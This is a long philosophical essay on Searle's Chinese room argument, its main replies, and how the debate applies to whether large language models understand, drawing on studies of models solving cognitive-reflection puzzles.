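Searle later restated the argument without giving the room such a central place. In *Can Computers Think?* (1984) and again in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he reasoned from three general premises:

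1. Programs are formal, or syntactic. They specify what to do with symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics. Thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. So programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The second premise concerns intentionality, the property of being about something. A wish for a cold beer is about beer, but Searle holds that the zeros and ones in a computer are about nothing until someone interprets them.

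The 1980 paper already contained the idea that computers have syntax but no semantics, but the thought experiment has a different role in the later version of the argument. In the first version, the man's failure to understand is itself a premise, whereas in the later version the room only supports or illustrates the third premise, which Searle regarded as a logical truth. If he was right about that, the argument does not need the room. He also thought no advance in technology could make a difference, because the argument depends on what a program is and not on how good programs are.

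Searle denied strong AI's claim that anything with the right program *must* have a mind. He did not conclude that computers cannot think, since he believed that one can describe the brain as a computer at some level and that brains think. Nor did he conclude that only living things can think. He then added the premise that brains cause minds, and inferred that anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's.

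In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked Searle's third premise, that syntax can never be enough for semantics. They agreed that the room does not understand Chinese, but thought Searle was in no position to know that the premise was true. They argued that it already assumes 90 per cent of the conclusion, so a supporter of strong AI has no reason to grant it.

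The Churchlands answered the Chinese room argument with an analogy. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. They imagined a critic who objects that a man waving a magnet in a dark room produces electromagnetic waves, on Maxwell's theory, yet the room stays pitch-black, so such waves cannot be enough for light. The critic is wrong, because the magnet moves about 10^15 times too slowly for anyone to see the result. People who do not yet know what light is are poor judges of what could produce it, and the Churchlands thought that we are in the same position with meaning.

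Searle replied that the cases differ because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas symbols, as symbols, can only bring about the next step of the program. He added that symbols have no particular meaning of their own. In the room, he could treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves, and someone looking through the window could read them as stock-market predictions.

The first half of this reply is true of a program that isn't running, but a running computer is a physical object whose states cause one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle could answer that a recipe also needs the right ingredients and that silicon may be the wrong ones. He may be right, but his argument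 would then depend on a claim about materials, which needs evidence, instead of a logical truth about symbols.

The chess example is stronger, though Searle exaggerated when he said that the possible readings are unlimited. As Block and others pointed out in reply to a similar argument of his, an interpretation has to fit what the system would have done with other inputs, not just what it actually did. A rulebook that answers every Chinese question sensibly is very unlikely to also produce sensible chess under one fixed translation. But more than one reading may still fit, and then something besides the pattern of symbols has to determine what the symbols mean.

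### From understanding to consciousness

In 2010 Searle described his 1980 argument as showing that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". But consciousness plays no part in the 1980 argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the argument does not directly support the new conclusion. The journalist Robert Wright goes further in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, objecting that the 1980 paper never mentions consciousness. It does so near the end, where Searle allows that a different chemistry might produce "consciousness, intentionality, and all the rest of it".

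The Chinese room thought experiment is badly suited to showing that a program can run without consciousness, because the man who runs it is conscious the whole time. It shows at most that he has no experience of understanding Chinese. It does not establish that nothing else in the room has experiences, so we cannot conclude from it that running the program produces no experience of understanding Chinese.

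Searle had a reason for treating the conclusions about understanding and consciousness together. In his later work, he held that a state can be about something in its own right only if it is at least potentially conscious, so a system that could not be conscious could not understand either. This is a separate theory of the mind, and anyone who uses it needs independent evidence that the system is not conscious. Someone who rejects the theory can hold that a program might produce understanding without producing experience.

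Daniel Dennett suspected Searle of confusing the claim that syntax cannot produce meaning with the claim that it cannot produce *consciousness* of meaning. That confusion would plausibly explain why the story is so persuasive. Readers imagine being the man in the room, notice that nothing in his experience has to do with hamburgers, and conclude that nothing else in the room has to do with them either.

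### The systems reply

When Searle presented the argument at universities, many listeners replied that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the man does not. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rulebook, the stacks of symbols and the paper he uses for his working. His role is like that of a computer's central processor, which nobody expects to understand Chinese on its own.

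Searle found it hard to believe that a man who does not understand Chinese could form a system that does when combined with bits of paper. His main answer was to imagine the man memorising the rules and symbols and doing all the work in his head, even outdoors. The man still understands no Chinese, and now "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him", so Searle concluded that the system does not understand Chinese either.

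This last step requires that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not, a principle Searle did not defend. Being inside something does not generally mean sharing its properties. Jack Copeland gives the example that parts of a cricketer's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a ball, though most cricketers could not solve them. A games console can run one character who speaks only Chinese and another who speaks only English, but the console itself does not speak only Chinese or only English.

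*Block's Reply*, from Texas A&amp;M University–Corpus Christi, sets Block's answer to Searle beside Searle's own words. Block argues that Bill's ignorance of Chinese does not show that a system he belongs to is ignorant of it, just as the fact that Bill has never sold uranium to North Korea does not show that his company has never done so. Memorising the rules makes the other parts of the system harder to see but does not remove them, because the man still copies symbols, now from one place in his memory to another instead of from one sheet of paper to another.

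The positive claim of the systems reply is that the system does understand Chinese. Block imagines that the man simulates Chinese as a nine-to-five job. During working hours, he answers everyone as the program dictates. If someone addresses him in English, he responds in Chinese with a request to speak Chinese. At five o'clock he stops, and reacts to Chinese like any English speaker who never learned it. Block concludes that two intelligent systems share one body, and that the English-speaking one runs the Chinese-speaking one without being aware of its thoughts. He compares this with cases of multiple personality, in which one personality is often unaware of the others.

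Searle had anticipated the idea of two subsystems. He said the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But that describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols. If a second mind exists, its thoughts are about hamburgers, and it need not know about squiggles, just as an English speaker need not know about the nerve signals involved in reading. To insist that the second system has only squiggles, Searle must assume that symbol manipulation cannot produce meaning, which is the claim the room was meant to support.

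The philosopher David Cole argues that if running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that person is not Searle. Suppose the people outside ask in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?" The program may return the Chinese for "noodles" when Searle had toast. Searle has not lied, because the answer is not his. His memories, opinions and tastes do not affect any of the other answers either. Some critics call this argument the virtual mind reply, because it attributes the understanding to an agent that the running program creates, rather than to Searle and the paper as a whole.

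Both sides should therefore expect the man not to understand. His failure is about equally likely whether or not the program creates a second mind, so it is almost no evidence about whether one exists. It would be informative only if the second mind's thoughts had to appear in the man's own mind, and people who defend Searle here tend to rely on that idea. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, finds it implausible that the man's calculations could produce an understanding that never enters his own consciousness.

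Searle had a stronger objection when he complained that his critics had not shown that the system *does* understand. He said their only reason to believe in a second mind was that the man had a program and gave the right answers, and whether that is a good enough reason was the point at issue. Block's uranium example exposes a gap in Searle's argument but does not show that the system understands. Searle also warned that if a program with inputs and outputs were enough, his stomach would understand things, since digestion can be described as information processing. This works against anyone who thinks that all information processing amounts to understanding, but a defender of the systems reply can demand much more, such as the ability to answer questions about a restaurant, which no stomach has.

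Whether a second mind is plausible depends on what the man has memorised. If he has memorised Block's list of every sensible conversation, there is no reason to believe in a second mind. The idea is much harder to dismiss if he has memorised a detailed description of how a particular Chinese speaker reasons, remembers and makes plans. Searle left out such details because he thought they made no difference.

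The story also makes an enormous task sound easy. A language model that uses all of its trillion weights to produce each token needs about two trillion multiplications and additions per token. A man who did one of these every second without sleeping would take about 63,000 years to produce a single token. Dennett thinks that speed matters to intelligence, because a creature that reacts too slowly cannot cope with its surroundings. Tim Maudlin denies that slowness rules out thought, and he seems to be right about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. But the scale of the task is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about what the man's work would and would not bring about.

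### The robot reply

A second group of critics agreed that a computer shut in a room could not understand Chinese, but proposed putting it in a robot. With a camera to see hamburgers and arms to pick them up, they argued, the computer could connect the symbol for a hamburger with the real thing, much as a child does.

Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he does not know this. In *Can Computers Think?*, the robot picks up a hamburger, which causes the hamburger symbol to arrive in the room, but he still does not know what the symbol means. Searle concluded that causal connections with the world are irrelevant unless some mind represents them.

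This again tests the man, although the claim is about the robot. The demand that a mind represent its own causal connections also seems too strong. A child can think about dogs without knowing how light from a dog reaches her eyes and affects her brain. In the following years, many philosophers developed causal theories of meaning, which hold that a state is about kiwis if it has the right kind of connection with them, whether or not anyone knows about it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor accused Searle of a simple fallacy. Even if a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbol and object, it does not follow that every link is wrong.

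But Searle was right that this reply gives up strong AI as he defined it. If a program needs a camera and a history of dealing with hamburgers before its symbols mean anything, the program alone is not enough. Two computers could run the same program and give the same typed answers even if only one had the connections that give its words meaning. A test of the typed answers alone could not tell them apart.

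### Simulated brains and a nation of neurons

Other critics suggested a program that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. If we deny that a machine running it understands the story, they asked, don't we also have to deny that the speaker does?

Searle replied by imagining that the man operates a huge set of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse in the speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to open, and after the right "firings" the pipes produce an answer in Chinese. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He said the program reproduces the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states. He compared it to a simulated rainstorm, which gets nobody wet, and later to a simulated stomach, which can't digest a pizza.

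The man's ignorance of Chinese is even weaker evidence in the water-pipe version, since he only turns taps. The argument then rests on the intuition that plumbing could not understand anything, but someone who knew the brain only as a mass of cells and chemicals might have the same intuition about the brain. The comparison with rainstorms is also inconclusive. A simulated storm leaves everyone dry, but a simulated pocket calculator gives real sums, and a proof from a simulated mathematician would be a real proof. The two sides disagree about whether a simulation of understanding would really understand, as a simulated calculator really adds, or would only represent understanding, as a simulated storm represents rain.

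Searle's position also has the awkward, though not contradictory, consequence that a person could lose all understanding without anyone being able to notice, and perhaps without being able to remark on it. Suppose surgeons replace a patient's failing neurons one by one with artificial ones that have exactly the same effects on their neighbours. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that, on Searle's view, the patient would probably keep talking just as before but eventually "stop meaning anything by it".

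Block (1978) described a much larger system of this kind in *The China Brain*, two years before Searle's paper. He imagined the government of China giving each of a billion citizens a two-way radio and a simple task, such as pressing a button when a certain light goes on and a certain letter is on display. Satellites show the letters to everyone. The radios link the citizens to one another and to an artificial body, and together they do for an hour what your brain does. Block aimed the example at functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. A functionalist seems committed to saying that the whole system has a mind, and can be in pain even if no citizen is.

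Block admitted that a brain, "a hunk of quivering gray stuff", doesn't obviously seem capable of having experiences either. But he argued that we know from our own case that brains can have them, and we don't know this about a nation of people linked by radio. He added that the system's designers built it to mimic us, which explains why it screams and winces even if it feels no pain.

Block's nation is a useful comparison with the Chinese room because nobody is tempted to judge the whole by a single member. Each citizen does roughly what a neuron does, and no neuron understands English. The doubt is about the whole system from the start, so the systems reply does not answer it. But the doubt is mainly about experience. Someone could share it and still think that the nation, for an hour, understands questions and works out the answers. This is how Block could doubt that the nation feels anything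 and later defend the idea that a system run by Searle would think.

The Churchlands objected that a billion people would be far too few to represent the complexity of a mind. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, they put the number needed at 10^30,000,000 or more, which is far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the Churchlands are right, anyone who claims to see that such a system would have no experiences is picturing something far simpler. Block could reply that a functionalist still has to say what would happen if such a system existed, but the example would lose most of its power to persuade.

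Searle extended his argument to neural networks, which the Churchlands thought more promising than hand-written programs, by imagining a "Chinese gym" full of people who speak only English. Each person does the work of a node or connection, and together they give correct answers in Chinese. Searle accepted that mental features might emerge from a big enough gym, as they do from neurons, but he insisted that they would not come from the computation, because one man could carry out the same computation step by step without understanding Chinese. His argument therefore relies again on what the man understands.

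### The other minds reply

Some of Searle's critics argued that he can judge whether other people understand Chinese only by their behaviour, so if he credits them with understanding, he must also credit a computer that behaves equally well. Turing had made much the same point against Jefferson.

Searle answered that he was asking what we ascribe to others when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. If understanding is more than computation and output, a system can have both without understanding. Searle was right that answering the evidential question of how we know does not settle the constitutive question of what we are ascribing.

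Searle's reply leaves open whether behaviour is evidence of understanding, but he addressed this when he discussed a robot with a complete simulation of a human brain and perfectly human behaviour. He agreed that it would be rational, "indeed irresistible", to believe that the robot had intentionality, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thought we would give up the belief if we learned that it ran a formal program. Searle therefore accepted behaviour as evidence of understanding, but thought that knowledge of the mechanism could cancel that evidence, just as learning that Jones was copying his chess moves cancels the evidence from his play.

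Since Jones copied his moves, we can explain his success without supposing that he has any skill. Discovering that a robot runs a program lets us explain its behaviour without supposing that it understands, but only if we already know that programs cannot produce understanding. Otherwise, the program may be how the robot understands, just as nerve cells are how people understand. Searle's treatment of the evidence therefore depends on his claim about syntax, and someone who doubts that claim has no reason to stop believing that the robot understands.

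### Two conclusions of very different strength

People cite the Chinese room for two conclusions that need quite different premises. One is that passing a test does not entail understanding, which means that there could be a system that passes and does not understand. The other is that no program is enough for understanding, which means that for every program there could be a system that runs it and does not understand. In logical notation, with ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", where x ranges over possible systems and p over programs:

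∃x (x passes the test, and x does not understand)

∀p ∃x (x runs p, and x does not understand)

One example of a system that passes a behavioural test without understanding is enough to show that passing does not entail understanding. The Chinese room is such an example if the whole room, and not just the man, fails to understand Chinese. Replacing the rulebook with Block's list of conversations makes the example safer, since hardly anyone would say that the man, or the man and the list together, understands Chinese. The example requires no theory of meaning, and it holds even if other programs would understand.

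To show that no program is enough for understanding, Searle needed a reason that applies to every possible program. He had two possible reasons. The first is that a man could follow any program without understanding, but this proves the point only if strong AI is a claim about the man, or if nothing he runs can understand more than he does. The second is that syntax never suffices for semantics, which the Churchlands had good reason to reject as an unargued premise. Neither reason is secure, so the Chinese room argument does not establish that no program is enough.

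Even if the Chinese room argument is sound, a computer might still understand something, because it might have the further causal powers that Searle thought necessary. He considered the idea that computers give off consciousness scientifically "out of the question", but he said that the argument was not meant to refute it.

The modest conclusion, that a system could pass a test without understanding, is enough to refute the argument that a model understands *because* it passed, since that argument treats passing as sufficient for understanding. Benchmarks are especially vulnerable to this objection because a rulebook for passing one, like a lookup table, would have to cover only the questions on it.

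The two conclusions also affect different parts of the calculation when someone estimates the odds that a system understands. If a system can pass without understanding, then P(S | not-U), the probability of the score without understanding, is above zero. If no program is enough for understanding, and ordinary computers have nothing besides their programs that could produce it, then P(U), the probability of understanding before anyone sees a score, is tiny. Someone who starts at a million to one against understanding, and thinks a certain score is 1,000 times likelier with understanding than without it, will still put the odds at 1,000 to one against after seeing that score. A follower of Searle and an enthusiast for benchmarks could therefore agree on how strong the evidence is but reach opposite conclusions about whether the system understands.

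### Do learned representations defeat the argument?

Schank's group wrote their program by hand, whereas language models learn from enormous amounts of text. Some recent critics think this difference defeats Searle's argument. Wright considers the argument refuted, claiming that language models have the semantics that Searle said computers lack.

Wright explains this with a small map of animals, where the first coordinate is how deadly an animal is and the second is its speed. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). The distance from the rattlesnake to the scorpion is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, and from the rattlesnake to the tiger √(2² + 7²), or about 7.3, so the map correctly places the rattlesnake nearer the scorpion. During training, a language model builds a map with thousands of dimensions, where words with similar meanings end up close together.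 Wright argues that a word's position on such a map represents its meaning much as a person's knowledge of tigers does, and that the man and his rulebook have nothing like it.

Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026), is more cautious. Kim thinks that the Chinese room, unlike some thought experiments, depends mostly on a picture of how a device works rather than on the structure of a situation. It is persuasive because we picture a fixed rulebook that someone else wrote, in which the symbols for "mountain" and "river" are no more related than any other two. Modern networks learn their own rules, and models trained separately on pictures and on text arrange concepts in partly similar ways. But Kim concedes that the formal argument may survive, and that a system can track structure without grasping it, as a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat.

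Searle would surely reply first that the man can run a language model too. Its weights are numbers that could fill an immense library, and it produces each token by multiplying and adding them. Given enough lifetimes, the man could do this without learning what a tiger is. Training makes no difference, since it is also arithmetic he could do by hand. The second premise of the 1980 argument is therefore as true of language models as it was of Schank's program. Structure is not entirely new either, since Schank's program also contained a representation of how restaurants work, as Searle said when he described it.

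Searle could also object that a map of words relates them only to one another. Wright's three pairs of numbers could equally describe three cars, with price in place of deadliness. A map with thousands of dimensions and many thousands of words leaves far fewer alternatives, but more detail does not by itself connect any word with an animal. Wright anticipates this objection and points to models that also process images. Given a picture of an apple, such a model can name the fruit and suggest desserts to make with it. Searle would say that the images only supply more symbols, as he said of the robot's camera.

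Learned representations do not refute Searle's argument as he stated it, but they strengthen the two replies he answered least well. According to the systems reply, the man with his pile of arbitrary rules is part of something that understands. It is more plausible that a system understands if it contains a detailed model of what its words are about and uses that model to answer new questions. The robot reply is also stronger, because systems that link words to images now exist.

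They also remove much of the support for the claim that syntax can never suffice for semantics. This claim was attractive because the symbols in the room seemed unrelated to one another or to anything outside. When a system's internal states are organised like the things they concern and respond to those things through a camera, Searle's followers have to say what else meaning requires. Searle's own answer was the causal powers of the brain, but he never specified which powers, so nobody can check whether a computer has them.

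## When the answer comes from processes the system does not itself understand

The man in Searle's Chinese room gives right answers by following rules he can read. People give right answers partly through processes they can't read or even notice, yet nobody concludes that people understand nothing. So anyone who cites how a language model computes its answers as a reason to deny that it understands has to say what people have that the model lacks.

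### People and their parts

Dennett introduced the personal and subpersonal levels in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), partly through an example about pain. A woman touches a hot stove and pulls her hand away. She can tell us that she did it because it hurt, but if we ask why she wants to be rid of something that hurts, she has nothing useful to add. Dennett thought that explanation at the personal level stops there. To go further, a scientist has to change the subject from the woman and her pain to nerve fibres and events in her brain. The new explanation shows how a creature with such parts can be someone who pulls her hand away because it hurts, and it adds to her explanation rather than correcting it.

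Dennett distinguished levels of explanation. The philosopher Stephen Stich drew a related distinction between kinds of internal state in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). A subdoxastic state (from the Greek *doxa*, belief) carries information and helps to cause a person's beliefs, but is not itself one of them. For example, the psychologist Eckhard Hess showed men two photographs of the same woman that differed only in the size of her pupils. The men tended to respond more warmly to the picture with larger pupils, but did not notice the difference. Their visual systems registered pupil size, and this affected what they thought of the woman, but they had no belief about her pupils.

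Stich proposed two marks of belief. People can normally become aware of their beliefs and state them. Beliefs also combine freely with one another to produce new ones, whereas a subdoxastic state contributes to only a narrow range of inferences. For example, a linguist might believe that if English follows a certain rule, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she comes to believe that English follows the rule, she will conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule exists only in the part of her brain that processes sentences, she won't draw that conclusion, even though she applies the rule whenever she speaks.

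Ordinary speakers are in the same position. They know at once that "she" can be Ann in "Ann said she was tired" but not in "She said Ann was tired". Few could state the rule, and linguists still argue about its exact form. Speakers understand both sentences without understanding the grammar their brains use to interpret them.

In blindsight, people have even less idea where their right answers come from. After surgeons removed part of his visual cortex, a patient known as D.B. reported seeing nothing in much of the left half of his visual field. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues reported in 1974 that he could still point to lights there and tell an X from an O far more accurately than chance. D.B. said he was guessing. Some researchers suspect that such patients have faint experiences that they hesitate to call seeing. Even if D.B. had such experiences, he could not have said what made his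 answers right.

Neither D.B. nor the English speaker is relying on a shortcut, because the processing in their brains tracks what makes the answer right. An examiner can expose a shortcut by changing the example, but the English speaker will handle any number of new sentences about Ann. To find out whether she understands the grammar, the examiner has to ask for something else, such as a reason for her answer or a conclusion that draws on her other knowledge.

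### Five machines and five widgets

A well-known puzzle shows how easily a right answer can come from the wrong process. Suppose 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets. How long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people say 100 minutes, because that continues the pattern. But 5 machines running for 5 minutes do 25 machine-minutes of work and produce 5 widgets, so each widget takes 5 machine-minutes. Therefore

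widgets = machines × minutes / 5

With 100 widgets and 100 machines, this becomes 100 = 100 × minutes / 5, so the answer is 5 minutes. Each machine makes one widget in that time, so 100 machines working at once make 100 widgets.

Someone who simply repeated a number from the question could also say 5. To expose this shortcut, the examiner can ask for 200 widgets from the 100 machines. Now 200 = 100 × minutes / 5, which gives 10 minutes, while the shortcut still gives 5. Different changes expose different shortcuts:

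| Question | Formula | Repeat the time stated | Repeat the commonest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes; how long for 100 machines to make 100? | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 machines make 5 widgets in 8 minutes; how long for 100 machines to make 100? | 8 | 8 | 5 or 100 |
| 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes; how long for 100 machines to make 200? | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Even someone who uses the formula can get right answers without seeing why it works. The formula assumes the machines work independently and at the same time. If 5 musicians take 5 minutes to play a piece, 10 musicians don't take half as long, and a person who understands the widget puzzle should be able to explain the difference.

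The puzzle became famous as one of three in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. All three have a tempting wrong answer, and the 3,428 people in Frederick's study got 41 per cent of the questions right. The usual explanation was that fast, automatic thinking, which psychologists call System 1, produces the wrong answer, and that people get the puzzle right only if slower, more effortful System 2 thinking corrects it.

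Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this explanation in *The Smart System 1* (2019), using another of the three puzzles. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10. Participants first had to answer within a few seconds while remembering a pattern, which left them little chance to reason. They then answered again without a time limit. Many who were right the second time had already been right the first time. De Neys has since suggested that people can use deliberation to justify an answer they have already reached by intuition.

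A person who understands a puzzle like the bat-and-ball problem may still get the answer from processing she could not describe. We credit her with understanding the puzzle because of what else she can do, such as explaining why the ball can't cost 10 cents. The answer alone would not distinguish her from someone who remembered it from a website.

### How language models did on the puzzle

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski tested a series of OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, on puzzles of these kinds. Because the originals were probably in the models' training data, the researchers created 50 new versions of each. In one version of the widget puzzle, 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours, and the model must work out how long 4 people need for 4 jackets. The right answer is 7 hours and the tempting one is 4. The new wording and numbers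 prevent a model from reciting the published answer, but it can still get the right answer by choosing the number that occurs most often.

Two small versions of GPT-3, babbage and curie, each got 15 per cent of the 150 puzzles right. All but one of their right answers were to widget puzzles, so each must have solved more than 40 per cent of those. Hagendorff and colleagues judged this success accidental, because these models tended to repeat the number that appeared most often in other tasks too. A much more capable version of GPT-3, davinci-003, solved only 2 per cent of the widget puzzles. It followed the questions well enough to give the tempting wrong answer to 80 per cent of all the puzzles. A benchmark made up only of widget puzzles would therefore have wrongly ranked babbage and curie above davinci-003.

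The researchers then showed davinci-003 some solved puzzles before each new one. Its score on widget puzzles rose from 2 to 92 per cent after two examples. On puzzles about something that doubles every day, where the answer is the total number of days minus one, its score rose from 12 to 92 per cent after seven examples. On bat-and-ball puzzles, which require a subtraction and a division, its score rose from zero to about 78 per cent after 30 examples. The model needed fewer examples when the rule was simpler. This would be expected if it was picking up rules for producing the answer, and it gives little reason to think that two examples taught it how machines share work.

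The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT got 59 per cent of the puzzles right, and GPT-4 about 95 per cent. The 455 people included in the analysis got 38 per cent. Hagendorff and colleagues could only speculate about the causes of the jump, because OpenAI had published little about how it trained the models. They thought the newer models had probably seen many similar puzzles, but considered this a less likely explanation for the results of another test, whose questions varied too much for a single rule to solve them. Those questions contained a false assumption, as in asking where on their bodies whales have their gills. GPT-4 dealt correctly with 88 per cent of them, and people with 26 per cent.

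These results are now out of date. GPT-4 scored almost as high as possible on the puzzles, and the agents that Chandra and colleagues tested in 2026 solved physics problems that would take an expert hours. Such a model is unlikely to get the 200-widget puzzle wrong. But a model that can solve a problem can still answer from memory when the problem looks familiar. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the boy's surgeon then says, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models still gave this answer in a version where the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people make a similar mistake when they answer the question of how many animals Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

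### The argument from subpersonal processing

The small models' success with widgets shows that right answers can come from processing that has nothing to do with understanding. Some sceptics want to conclude much more, namely that none of a language model's answers comes from understanding, however well its processing tracks the problem. One can state their argument as follows:

1. A language model's answers come entirely from subpersonal processing. The computer multiplies and adds numbers, and no single multiplication is a thought about widgets.
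2. If an answer comes entirely from subpersonal processing, it does not come from the system's own understanding.
3. So none of a language model's answers comes from its own understanding.

But the same argument applies to people. A person's answers come from nerve cells exchanging signals, and no single signal is a thought about widgets. If the second premise is true, it seems to follow that no person's answer comes from understanding.

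The argument looks good because "entirely" can mean two things. It may mean that an account of the parts can explain every step by the step before. The first premise is then true of models, and most scientists would accept it for people too. But people do understand things, so on this reading the second premise is false. Or "entirely" may mean that the processing of the parts is all there is, and that no description of the whole system as understanding something is true. The second premise is then true, but the first already includes the claim that the model does not understand, which a sceptic would have to establish in some other way.

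A model can understand the puzzle without understanding the multiplications that produce its answer. If understanding something required understanding the processes behind that understanding, the result would be a regress. To understand those processes, a person would need further processes, which she would have to understand as well.

The distinction between levels can even help defend a model. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues explain that the software may split the word into three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters. They compare the failure to a limit of perception. If someone misreads a number on the board because of poor eyesight, we don't conclude that they can't do arithmetic.

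Sceptics can still repair the argument, but they would have to name something that makes an achievement belong to the whole system, and show that people have it and language models don't.

### "It only predicts the next token"

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) reject the common argument that language models don't understand because they only predict text, which they call the redescription fallacy. They say that people who argue this way overlook the later training that adapts models for other purposes, such as following instructions, and mistake the training objective for a full description of what the system does.

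The widget puzzle illustrates the second mistake. Two models could both give "5" a high probability as the next token, one because it copies the most common number and the other because it works out how many machine-minutes a widget takes. Both are predicting the next token, so we can't tell from that description whether either of them understands the puzzle.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, apply the same reasoning to evolution. They joke that, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, human beings could be called "just next-child producers". Their serious point is that a simple objective can produce a complicated system. They add that some prominent theories describe the brain as a prediction device. If one of those theories is right, the claim that simple predictive objectives rule out thought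 would also imply that people don't think.

Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Our ancestors may have evolved in a richer environment than a collection of online text, and that may have mattered for the development of thought. The analogy defeats the claim that training on prediction *cannot* lead to understanding, but it is not evidence that such training has done so in any particular model. They leave that question to further research.

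Cappelen and Dever answered the "just autocomplete" objection by saying that a system can both predict text and understand it. Grzankowski and colleagues add that a sceptic would have to show both that explaining the system's behaviour by prediction rules out explaining it by understanding, and that prediction is the better explanation.

They doubt that the explanations usually compete. We can explain why someone reached for a glass by her thirst or by her nerves and muscles, and most people accept both. To predict what follows "2 + 2 =", a model has to do arithmetic, or something that gives the same result, so it could learn arithmetic or logic while learning to predict. Some philosophers think that nerve signals leave nothing for thirst to explain, but that argument applies to people as well as models.

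Prediction is not always the better explanation. If a model understands how machines share work, we should expect it to answer 10 when someone asks about 200 widgets, and we can check whether it does, whereas "it predicts the next token" would fit any answer, right or wrong. Prediction seems simpler because it does not mention mental states, but simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good.

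Facts about training sometimes undermine a particular piece of evidence. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a model that reports having experiences. Its training text is full of such reports by people, so we should expect the model to produce them whether or not it has any experiences. Similarly, many websites print the widget puzzle with its answer, so a model is likely to get the published version right even without understanding it. This is a reason to discount that answer, but not a right answer to a problem that has never been published.

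Another argument is that models can't understand because of how they are trained. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model's text has no basis in communicative intent, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", and that readers supply the meaning themselves. This is a better argument than the one from prediction, because it identifies something people have that models might lack. But it bears mainly on whether a model means anything by its words. Someone who had learned arithmetic from a book, without ever discussing it with anyone, could still understand why, if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, 100 machines make 100 widgets in the same time.

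### What would make it the system's own understanding

Stich identifies two marks of belief, which are integration with other beliefs and availability for report. These are also the obvious candidates for what makes understanding belong to the whole system.

The Müller-Lyer illusion shows what a lack of integration is like. Two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you measure them. The knowledge that they are equal does not reach the processing that makes them look different. By contrast, a well-integrated grasp of the widget puzzle affects what a person thinks about other things. She can work out how many machines it would take to finish in one minute, notice that a factory's delivery promise is impossible, and see why adding cooks doesn't make a cake bake faster.

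By this standard, earlier language models had a mixed record. In *The Reversal Curse* (2024), Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time. Much of what it had learned in one direction was therefore unavailable in the other. Yet models could reverse such a fact when it appeared in the conversation itself. People show milder versions of the same pattern. Most find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards, for example. Hussain and colleagues treat such results as evidence that a model's cognitive abilities are limited, not that it has none.

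Integration comes in degrees, and it may be good in one subject and poor in another. It is therefore useful for finding out what a given model understands, but poorly suited to proving that no language model understands anything. An examiner can test integration with questions that connect subjects, whereas a high score on 50 puzzles of one type is weak evidence of it.

Availability for report would explain why D.B.'s case seems so odd. He could use the information about the X when someone made him guess, but he couldn't offer it as a reason for anything or act on it unprompted. Block made the idea more precise by distinguishing phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, speech and action. In 1995 he imagined a "superblindsighter", a patient who has learned to prompt his own guesses. He simply knows that there is an X on his left,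 and he can reason from that knowledge and talk about it, but he has no visual experience of the X.

This patient seems to know, as D.B. did not, that there is an X on his left. If so, access made the difference, without any change in visual experience. Masley (2026) similarly holds, in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, that understanding mostly does not depend on consciousness of either kind, and that where it does, it depends on features of access that current models can replicate. People who treat experience as the criterion for understanding would disagree. They need a stricter definition than Goldstein and Stanovsky's, which D.B. would have met if he had told an X from an O as well as an expert, since he was conscious.

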